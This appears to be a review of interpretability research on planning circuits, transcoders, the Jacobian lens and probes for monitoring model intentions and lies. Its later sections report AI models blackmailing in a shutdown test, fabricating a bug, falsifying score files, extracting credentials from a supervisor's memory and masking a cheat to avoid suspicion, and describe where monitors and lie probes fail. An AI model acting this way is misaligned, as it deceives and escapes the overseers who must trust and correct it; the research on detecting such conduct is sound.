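Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the CLT lacked the right features or the model doesn't always plan. They also estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are selected successes. *What’s the plan?* (2026), which compares several language models, reports planning circuits that resemble Haiku's.

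### Planning in the Qwen-3 models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in five open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They don't count it as planning if a probe can merely predict a later word, since a probe would also succeed on a model that always outputs the same word. Their definition has two parts:

- **Forward planning:** a representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later than the next token.
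- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

For example, a model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and that representation may later cause it to output "Austin". But this would be backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to output "is" first, which is unlikely because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

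The main task used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word is "an", but only because the word after it is "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest models always chose "a", and the models in between improved with size. On a similar task with "is" and "are", smaller models could calculate that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

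Attribution graphs showed features for "accountant" activating features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the correct article less likely, though mainly when that article was "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the planning features by five made "an" much more likely, whereas multiplying random features didn't help. Boosting the planning features worked even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often failed at the task.

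The accountant feature raises the score of "an" mostly through other features, not directly. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features and repeated the experiment, the effects became much weaker. Another result fits less well with planning. Strongly activating the planning features often made the models output the planned word, but seldom made them output "a" or "an" first.

The evidence for longer plans is weaker. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 opening lines for rhyming couplets, and the largest model completed about 60% with an exact rhyme. They suppressed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line and activated the rhyme features from another couplet. The two larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

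To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the new line and the original. With the new rhyme's features still active, the models were about equally likely to produce that rhyme after either line, so the new wording evidently didn't lead into it any better than the original did. A few features in the larger models seemed to plan short phrases, such as "in the night", but they appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

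### Does finding a plan require features that span layers?

Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders, so researchers can find at least simple plans without features that span layers. The features for planned words were also ordinary. The accountant feature isn't specific to planning, and Haiku's feature for "green" responds to that word in many contexts, including misspellings. A single-layer sparse autoencoder could well contain both, but it wouldn't show that a feature active at a line break affects a word at the end of the next line. The researchers found this by examining the connections between features and changing the features in the model.

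It is unclear whether CLTs would find more plans than single-layer dictionaries. Haiku showed backward planning over a whole line and the Qwen models mostly didn't, but the two studies used different models, dictionaries and tests. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the gap to the models' abilities. Neither study traced the same planning prompt with both kinds of dictionary. In a vision model, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that both kinds replaced the MLPs about equally well, so the advantage of CLTs in language models may not extend to all models.

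### When a CLT skips a step

The main objection to CLTs is that they can skip a step the model takes. The fullest account of the experiments behind *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* is a post on the forum LessWrong. The researchers built a small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), setting its weights by hand so that the first layer computes the two XORs and the second layer combines them.

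A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) perfectly reproduced the outputs of both layers of a two-layer network without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four activated on the inputs for which the answer is true, four activated on inputs for which one of the XORs is false, and all eight wrote directly to the second layer's output. In this CLT, the second layer doesn't depend on the XOR results, but the real network fails when its second layer is cut off from them. Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps because their first-layer features can't write to the second layer's output.

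Training can favour the shortcut because the sparsity penalty in *Circuit Tracing* depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's output directions. A feature that writes with length 1 to each of four layers has a joined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features with the same outputs have a total length of 4. TopK limits only the number of active features, so the extra outputs are not penalised at all.

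Some evidence suggests that the same problem occurs in real language models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In Gemma 2 2B, almost all the direct contributions to the answer came from the first two layers of the CLT, whereas per-layer transcoders gave all layers a similar share. However, a CLT that only merged duplicate features would also shift activity to earlier layers, so these results don't show that either CLT skipped any computation.

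Gemma can recite the MIT License, a widely copied software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", it continues with "sell". The per-layer graph included features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT's graph had no equivalent features, which suggested that the model had simply memorised the text. The interventions make the per-layer account more plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the true computation.

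One reader of the post replied that a different mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, which the experiment with the small network didn't test. The researchers answered that two methods can give the same result on every input and still work differently. The CLT also makes a wrong prediction about an intervention, because it implies that changing the XOR results would leave the second layer's output unchanged. Another reader saw the licence example as just one missing feature. The researchers agreed that a feature was missing, but argued that the sparsity penalty makes such omissions systematic.

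This objection doesn't undermine the rhyming result, because Lindsey and colleagues tested the planned words in Haiku itself. If anything, a CLT that tends to omit intermediate steps would reveal too few plans, which may partly explain why they found none in half of the poems.

The researchers thought the most promising fix was to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to, as the crosscoder penalty does. One reader tried this with Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, but the researchers hadn't tested it.

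### Per-layer transcoders can be wrong too

Per-layer transcoders can't skip layers, but they may still learn a different rule from the one the MLP uses. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders to imitate a layer that returns the absolute value of each input number. Normally they learned the layer's own method, with separate features for positive and negative values of each number. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, account for 5% of the data. The original layer treats this input like any other, but the transcoder memorised it with a special feature, because training penalises one active feature less than three.

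The outputs are correct, but their causes are not. In the real layer, the first output depends only on the first input. With the special feature, it also depends on the second and third. A layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, captures this difference. Adding a penalty on the mismatch between the two Jacobians removed the special feature almost completely:

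penalty = ‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

A penalty of this kind might also discourage a CLT from skipping steps, since a skipped layer's predicted output no longer depends on that layer's input. Olah tested the penalty only on the single-layer example and calls the work very preliminary.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared the Jacobians of six sets of Gemma 3 transcoders with those of the original MLPs. In late layers, the transcoders' cosine similarity with the real Jacobian was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons. Almost all the agreement came from transcoder features that closely resembled single neurons. Per-layer transcoders are therefore not a reliable standard for judging CLTs. *Circuit Tracing* found that replacement models built from per-layer transcoders and from CLTs reproduce how changes to features spread with broadly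 similar accuracy.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Attribution graphs show what information attention moved, but not why the model attended to one token rather than another. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that attention went there because the word before it was also "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" in the prompt, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct.

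*Circuit Tracing* keeps attention frozen at its original patterns during interventions, so effects that work by redirecting attention are missing from both the prediction and the result. For example, when Haiku had to give the opposite of "small", Lindsey and colleagues found that the graph didn't show the link between the antonym features and the features for "large", because that link seems to depend on where attention heads attend.

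Attention also matters in the Qwen couplets. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line ending make the model attend back to the end of the first line, which brings the rhyming sound forward. Hanna and Ameisen needed separate experiments to establish this part of the circuit.

In principle, transcoder features can explain attention too. A head's attention score is a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. But with 100 active features at each position, every score has 10,000 pairs. Several heads may also perform a function together, which makes explanations of individual heads misleading. Franco and colleagues' method, described earlier, reduces the problem to a few directions. Draye and colleagues' software still freezes attention, but they call including attention an important next step and cite work by Kamath et al. (2025) on tracing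 it in attribution graphs.

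## What does the Jacobian lens find in the middle layers?

The Jacobian lens does not need the trained dictionary or the separate graph for each prompt that researchers used to find the planned words. For each layer, it gives every token in the model's vocabulary a direction that tends to make the model produce that token, now or later in the text. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and applied it mainly to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. At any moment, the few active directions made up a small part of the activity in the middle layers, but some kinds of answer depended heavily on them.

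### From small changes to words

The lens uses a Jacobian, the table of derivatives introduced earlier, here taken from one layer to the final layer. If the residual stream has 1,000 dimensions, the table for layer 10 has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The entry in row 5, column 8 is the change in the final layer's fifth number divided by the very small change in layer 10's eighth number that caused it. Attention can carry the change to later token positions, so each later position has its own table.

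These sensitivities vary from prompt to prompt because the layers in between are nonlinear. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average them:

Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the stream at layer l and position t, and h(final, t′) is the stream at the final layer and position t′, where t′ is the same as t or later. The average covers 1,000 text samples of 128 tokens each, although ten samples gave good results.

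Averaging over prompts separates an activation's general effect on the model's output from its effect on one prompt. Suppose moving the activation slightly in some direction always raises the score of "France" by 1. It also raises the score of "Paris" by 3, but only when the text calls for a capital city, which happens in one prompt in a hundred. The average effect is 1 for "France" and 0.03 for "Paris", so the lens associates the direction with "France".

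To read an activation, researchers multiply it by Jₗ and apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W norm(Jₗ hₗ))

The norm step rescales the vector, W turns it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked tokens are the readout. The logit lens is the special case where Jₗ is the identity, so it assumes that every layer uses the final layer's directions.

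### Effect and association

Regression measures how two quantities vary together, while a Jacobian measures how one responds to a change in the other. In the earlier example of two unconnected brain areas that receive the same signal, regression can predict the second area's activity from the first's, but the Jacobian is 0 because changing the first area doesn't affect the second.

The tuned lens also learns from associations, which is why it can skip ahead to the answer. On a question with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from early on. Of the three lenses, the tuned lens predicted the model's next token best and the Jacobian lens worst. But the Jacobian lens was the most reliable at recovering a known intermediate concept on all six sets of prompts that tested this. On two-step questions,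 removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the concept changed the output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction.

Under some conditions, the average derivative and regression give the same answer. For activations x with a Gaussian distribution, a result called Stein's lemma states that

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)]

where μ is the mean of x and Σ is its covariance matrix. The left side is the average derivative of g, and the right side gives the weights for predicting g(x) from x by linear regression. Gurnee and colleagues point out that real activations aren't Gaussian and that the output also depends on other things, such as earlier tokens.

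Averaging can also hide an effect. If a model computes a XOR b as a + b − 2ab, the derivative with respect to a is 1 when b is 0 and −1 when b is 1. If both values of b are equally common, the average is 0, so the lens misses a's role in the XOR, just as linear regression does. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that the lens favours "coherent" features, which are roughly directions along which a small change grows through the later layers in a consistent way.

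### How large is the J-space, and where is it?

A model has more tokens than its stream has dimensions, so the lens's directions can span the whole stream. To pick out a smaller part, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all positively weighted sums of a few of these directions, usually at most 25. For example, with three directions in a plane and a limit of one, the J-space would be three rays from the origin, and most of the plane would lie outside it.

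The limit of 25 comes from the activations. At each position, the researchers added directions until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. The median number of directions added was about 25 in the middle layers. These directions never explained more than 10% of the variance, after subtracting what the same number of random directions explained.

Twenty-five directions amount to fewer than 25 separate ideas, because related words appear together. After the model read "shark" in a list, the readout also included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the list contained unrelated words, the readout at any comma included only about six of the words already read across all the middle layers combined, and one or two in a single layer.

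The J-space carries recognisable content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones mostly predict the next token. To check the lower boundary without the lens, the researchers replaced a country name in the input with a blend of two. In early layers, the activation shifted smoothly with the blend's proportions. From about 38% depth, it stayed close to what one country or the other would produce and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. Something in the model does change at that depth, but earlier layers might still hold content in a form the lens can't read.

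### Reporting a concept and holding it in mind

In the simplest experiment, researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the readout showed "Soccer", which was also the model's answer. When the researchers replaced the activation's component along the "Soccer" direction with an equal one along the "Rugby" direction, the answer changed to "Rugby". This result is partly expected by construction, since the lens selects directions for their effect on tokens. A test described below compares these directions with others that represent the same concept.

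In another experiment, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. "Orange" ranked first in the readout in several layers, although the model wrote only the copied sentence. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the readout, followed by "seven" in later layers.

The effect of telling the model to concentrate on a topic is weaker evidence of deliberate control than it first seems, because just naming the topic in the prompt put it in the readout on most trials, and the instruction added only a little. Telling the model that the topic was irrelevant was a better test, because it reduced the topic's presence well below the level produced by just naming it. Telling the model not to think about the topic had little effect.

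### Swapping a step in unspoken reasoning

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model can first infer that the animal is a spider. The word "spider" appeared in the Jacobian lens readout, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

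Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, "8", which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8". This makes it less likely that the "spider" swap changed the answer directly because the "spider" direction contains some of "8".

An arithmetic prompt gives clearer evidence. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order. Replacing 21 with 63 made the answer 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely, and replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) more likely. The effect of 63 depended on which intermediate result it replaced, so later layers were calculating with it. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

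The lens also found a planned rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night," the readout at the start of the next line showed "fight", and the line ended with "coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the plan also affected the word before the rhyme, as backward planning requires.

To test whether the J-space matters more than other directions for the same concept, the researchers derived a direction for each concept from average activations, without using the lens, and split each direction into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the reporting experiment and 10–15% in the reasoning experiment. The table shows how often swapping each part worked.

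| What the researchers swapped | Reporting: new concept among the top five outputs | Two-step questions: expected new answer |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The remainder had some effect on reasoning, but most of it disappeared when the researchers stopped the remainder from changing the J-space in later layers. The small J-space part therefore accounted for most of the total effect in both tasks.

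A single direction can also serve several tasks. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none with numbers. The model may handle the number questions outside the J-space, or its directions for numbers may not match the ones the lens assigns to number words.

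### What the model can do without the J-space

Some tasks use information that is in the J-space but don't depend on the J-space copy. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said French when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

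In other tasks, the information doesn't enter the J-space. A model that continues text with fixed-width lines must track each line's length. No numbers appeared in the readout during this task, and swapping numbers didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked the model for the line's length, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed its answer.

The researchers then removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. When the band covered most of the middle layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero. Scores for sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. Performance on translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 with nothing removed. Performance on maths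 problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

The division between fluent and flexible processing isn't entirely clear-cut. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't need the J-space. Yet performance dropped sharply on TriviaQA, a test that mostly asks for facts. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict whether a given computation will use the J-space.

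### Unspoken content about intentions

The lens has also shown content related to a model's intentions that didn't appear in its output. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. Before the model wrote anything, the readout showed "leverage" and "black" (the first token of "blackmail") on the emails about the affair, then "threat" and "survival" on the shutdown notice. These words also describe the situation, so they don't show that the model intended blackmail. It didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

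The readout also contained "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test, although it still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains assessments of the work by three groups of outside researchers. One commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, considers the blackmail result less reliable than the reasoning experiments. The intervention may have changed the model's behavior only by stopping it from writing words such as "test", since what a model has written affects what it does next. Nanda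 still expects some real effect, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test.

In two cases from the safety audit of Opus 4.6, the model's actions matched the readout:

- **A fabricated bug:** The model failed to find a bug in some code, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared as it changed course, and "fake" appeared on the word "add", before its text mentioned anything deceptive.
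- **Falsified scores:** The model had to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. "Manipulation" appeared while it typed the false values, and "realistic" appeared in the sentence where it decided to make the edit.

The lens also helped explain why Opus 4.5 ignored some fabricated search results and made up others. While the model read the fabricated results, the readout showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests the model took them for an attempt to manipulate it. Nanda found this impressive because the explanation wasn't obvious from the transcript.

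Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, one of which had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were common in the lens's readout at the start of this model's responses, but almost absent for a normal model. However, many of these words already appeared after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before it had practised cheating, so they may partly reflect the subject of its training rather than an intention to cheat.

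The second model had a hidden goal of pleasing reward models, the systems that score answers during training, by exploiting their biases. The Jacobian lens showed "reward" or "bias" even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", while the logit lens showed neither word. Nanda rates this result highly, but warns that narrow training can make a model represent its training topic all the time. Real models might not show such a clear sign.

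A training experiment gives better evidence that this kind of content can affect behaviour. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections based on ethical principles when interrupted mid-task, then tested it without interruptions. When the model had to report progress on tasks where an agent had already fabricated a bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, but had no effect on the model before this training. In a second test, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

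### Do SAE features contain the same content?

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same layers contain at least some of what the Jacobian lens finds. Gurnee and colleagues passed each feature's direction through the lens and checked whether the readout concentrated on a few tokens. In the middle layers, up to about 15% of features met their threshold, not counting those that mainly promote the next word. Many of the other features recorded details such as the loop variable in code.

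One feature responded most strongly to passages of scientific prose, so a researcher might have labelled it "technical exposition". The Jacobian lens translated its direction into the words "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature was also active on the blackmail prompt, and with it suppressed, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28 of 50. The single-layer dictionary had therefore captured the relevant feature, but the passages that activated it most strongly were misleading about its role. The researchers understood the feature better once they knew how its direction affected the output.

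Some SAE features may match the model's own directions better than the lens does. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next MLP responds to a direction, compared with a random one. In the middle layers, its response to the lens's directions rose to about ten times the random level, while its response to the output directions of single neurons stayed near that level. But in the early part of the middle layers, the MLP responded even more strongly to the SAE features most aligned with the J-space than to the lens's directions.

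Each lens direction stands for one token, so concepts that span several tokens, such as "blackmail", are harder to find. Readouts and swaps both worked less well for intermediate concepts of this kind. SAE features aren't tied to single tokens. Nanda expects SAEs to capture more of the important concepts, but also many more unimportant ones.

The researchers also compared the tools by giving them to an automated investigator, which judged 18 claims about what a model had represented in six transcripts. The investigator did slightly better with the lens than with SAEs on four claims and worse on one. The reference answers came from a third interpretability method, which may be wrong. The test compares how useful the tools are rather than what they capture, and the researchers report no search for matching SAE features in the fabrication cases. It is therefore unclear how much of the J-space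 a good single-layer dictionary would miss.

### Is the J-space a communication subspace?

The J-space resembles the communication subspace between V1 and V2. Each is a small part of a population's activity, identified by its relation to something downstream rather than by its variance. MLPs also respond strongly to the J-space, which makes it a real example of small directions that later layers amplify.

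The J-space is tied to words and to the model's final output. If layer 20 sends layer 30 a signal that doesn't consistently make any word more likely, reduced-rank regression between the two layers could find it, but the Jacobian lens might not. In the line-length experiment, the model's line breaks depended on a length that didn't appear in the J-space. Later layers can therefore depend on activity outside the J-space, so this activity is not "private" in the sense used for V1.

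The J-space also isn't a fixed subspace, because different directions are active on different inputs. A few are active at a time, but together they span most of the stream. Deleting all of them would remove nearly everything, whereas Semedo could delete V1's predictive dimensions and still predict other V1 neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues prefer to compare the J-space with the "global workspace" in a theory of the brain. In this theory, many specialised processes run separately, and a small amount of information becomes available to all of them. The theory concerns which information people can report and reason with. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

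Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels to it in the J-space's limited capacity and its use by many processes. They also note that the brain's workspace probably relies on specialised neurons and on signals that circulate in loops. The J-space, by contrast, uses the same units as everything else in the stream, and information passes through the layers only once for each token. In another commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long question whether "global" is the right word, because nobody has shown that the rest of a language model consists of separate modules.

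Dehaene and Naccache also suggested a test based on experiments showing that people need more control to avoid an obvious answer than to give it. Gurnee and colleagues wrote 63 prompts that each implied a concept, such as France, without naming it. Removing the concept's direction early in the middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept. But when the model had to name something else, removing the direction made it give the forbidden answer about five times as often. The direction was therefore necessary for avoiding the answer but not for giving it, which a list of a layer's features wouldn't show.

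### Reproductions on other models

Nanda and two collaborators fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 text samples. They reproduced the experiments on reporting a concept and on holding one in mind, but the effects were weaker or less consistent than in Claude. Tests with other languages and misspelled words also worked.

On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the swaps don't show that the model reasoned through the concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris had closely related directions. The experiments on rhymes and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the setup or because Qwen is a weaker model.

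In Qwen, the same group also found that Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared in the readout after ambiguous sentences, such as puns and isolated lines of verse. Steering the activations away from these tokens made the model less likely to recognise the pun or continue the rhyme. The group chose these prompts because the tokens were prominent in their readouts, and it considers the finding preliminary.

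The LessWrong post *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method did not replicate on GPT-2, which is much smaller and older than the large commercial models Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the J-space depends on model size. Researchers can now test this more easily because *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides ready-made lenses for eight models.

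## What does this mean for monitoring a model's goals and intentions?

The Jacobian lens showed the word "manipulation" while a model was falsifying scores, and attribution graphs showed a rhyme a model had chosen in advance. Readings like these might let a monitor (an automatic check that runs alongside a model) raise an alarm before the model does something harmful. But it matters whether the monitor detects a concept, an intention or a goal.

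A model represents the concept of deception if its activations encode that deception is relevant, as they would when it summarises a novel about a con artist. It intends to deceive if it represents a deception of its own and this representation causes it to deceive. It has a goal if the same outcome shapes what it does in many different tasks.

A probe can often read a concept from one layer, since it needs only a direction along which the activations vary with that concept. An intention also depends on what happens next. For example, later layers might turn a layer 20 direction that represents deleting a file into either a delete command or a refusal. The complete activations at layer 20 determine how likely each of these is as the next token, but the value along one direction doesn't. If the model would act only a hundred tokens later, the outcome also depends on any text that arrives before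 then, such as an error message. Evidence of a goal has to come from several tasks, so no single activation can provide it.

Whether a linear probe can detect lying can depend on which layers it reads. Lie-detection researchers commonly say that a model lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. Let s be 1 if the model affirms a statement and 0 if it denies it, and let b be 1 if the model believes the statement and 0 if it believes the opposite. The model is lying when s and b differ, which is when s XOR b is 1. As in the earlier XOR example, if a layer holds only s and b and all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe can read both concepts but can't detect lies better than chance. Adding more layers helps the linear probe only if one of them has already computed the mismatch, whereas a nonlinear probe could compute it from s and b at the original layer.

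### A feature with two opposite effects

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, describes a feature that is easy to misread. A user asked an early version of the model to fix a bug and push a signed commit, but the model didn't have the credentials to sign it. It searched the file system for them and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the process supervising it.

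Anthropic had trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. A feature for security risks and data leaks activated when the model first inspected the running processes. Another, for unsafe and risky code, peaked when the model suggested tools that could copy the supervisor's memory.

These features might have been part of a restraining thought, such as "this is risky, so I shouldn't do it". Suppressing them would then make the model more aggressive. Anthropic tested the unsafe-code feature by adding its direction to the activations, or subtracting it, at every token position, and the results were different:

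- Subtracting the direction reduced the search for credentials. The model didn't consider looking in the supervisor's memory and continued the task by ordinary means.
- Adding the direction strongly also reduced the search, because the model called the task unsafe and refused to continue.

In some other settings, adding a moderate amount of the feature made the misbehaviour more common, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the action and a negative judgement of it, so weak activation makes the model more likely to think of the action, while at strong activation the judgement leads to a refusal. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative, which fits this account, but the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13.

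The idea that a thought restrains the model is partly right, but suppressing this feature didn't remove the restraint. In a separate set of transcripts, however, adding directions for "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model stop to think less often and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Adding directions for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effects.

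A monitor that watched only the unsafe-code feature could raise the same alarm for a model about to steal credentials and for one about to refuse. A model may also be aware of a risk and go ahead anyway. In its later system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless actions while its internals indicated that it was aware of breaking the rules.

Anthropic also used the features to search transcripts from training. It flagged a transcript when a feature for something like deception or unsafe behaviour reached the top 1% of its usual range. A second model then had to discard the cases in which Mythos Preview was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. The remaining transcripts were a useful list for people to review, but the features alone hadn't distinguished between representing a concept and intending to act on it.

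In one case, the features did help to show what the model intended. The model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task, but one of its search queries was too broad and returned the answer. No worrying features were active while it wrote the query, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. Features for strategic manipulation were active when the model then widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion. Its written reasoning also revealed this last step, because the model wrote that it wanted the interval to look "tight but not implausibly tight".

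### Lie detectors that read one layer

Goldowsky-Dill et al. (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of models instructed to be honest or deceptive. They reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold. With the correction, the detection rate was 73.2%.

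Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested several lie detectors in two situations. In the first, they prompted a model to lie about trivia questions it could answer correctly. In the second, they used models they had trained to hide information. One of these, for instance, translated into French as if the user were female but said it did not know the user's gender.

The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer. Random guessing would score 0.5 on both measures.

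| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill et al.'s type of probe, at one layer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?", at one layer | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using the model's replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

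The researchers set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests. If the false-positive rate was also 1% on the models trained to lie, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means the probe caught only about 5% of lies, and 0.65 means it caught about 31%. An AUROC of 0.75 shows that the probes could still distinguish lies from honest answers better than chance, so part of the problem is that a threshold set on ordinary answers doesn't work well for these models.

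The "did you lie?" probe worked well when a prompt told a model to hide the user's gender, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its failure on the trained models seems to come from the training rather than the type of lie. Goldowsky-Dill et al.'s type of probe was near chance in both cases. Cooney and colleagues suggest trying probes that read several layers.

### One layer or several?

Wu and Wei (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They trained two kinds of probe on 20 models, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. One reads the last token at a single layer, and the other reads every token at every layer. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the first has 3,584 weights and the second has 100,352.

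Which was better depended on the number of labels. When the task was to tell true statements from false ones in a 32-billion-parameter model, the one-layer probe did better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and the all-layer probe did better with more. Wu and Wei fitted this formula to the all-layer probe's error, which they define as 1 − AUROC:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

N is the model's size in billions of parameters, D is the number of labels, and E(N) is the error that remains with unlimited labels. For truth judgement in the Qwen2.5 models, B is 3,400 and E(N) is 0.15 × N^(−0.22). With 32 billion parameters, the formula gives an error of 0.23 with 1,000 labels, 0.09 with 10,000, and 0.07 with unlimited labels.

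Reading every layer eventually gave only a small advantage. Wu and Wei used fits to smaller models to predict that, with a million labels, the error would be 0.065 for the all-layer probe and 0.077 for the one-layer probe. Some of that gap may come from reading every token instead of just the last. The number of labels at which the all-layer probe becomes better also varies. Switching to it at 10,000 labels picked the better probe, or one almost as good, in only 68% of the cases they sampled.

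These tasks involve concepts, not intentions. The models read text that someone else supplied, and the labels describe that text. In the "sycophancy" task, for example, an assistant in the text agrees with a user's claim, and the label is whether the claim is false. A probe could do well without learning anything about what the model itself would do.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to intentions in *Telling FIBS*. They define their target as statements that the model believes are false, and avoid claiming to detect deceptive intent. In most of their 163,016 training transcripts, the falsehood is clear from the text, as when an assistant misreports the result of a tool it has just used.

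To monitor an agent, they inserted a question after each of its steps, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". This turns a question about what the agent is up to into one about whether a statement is true.

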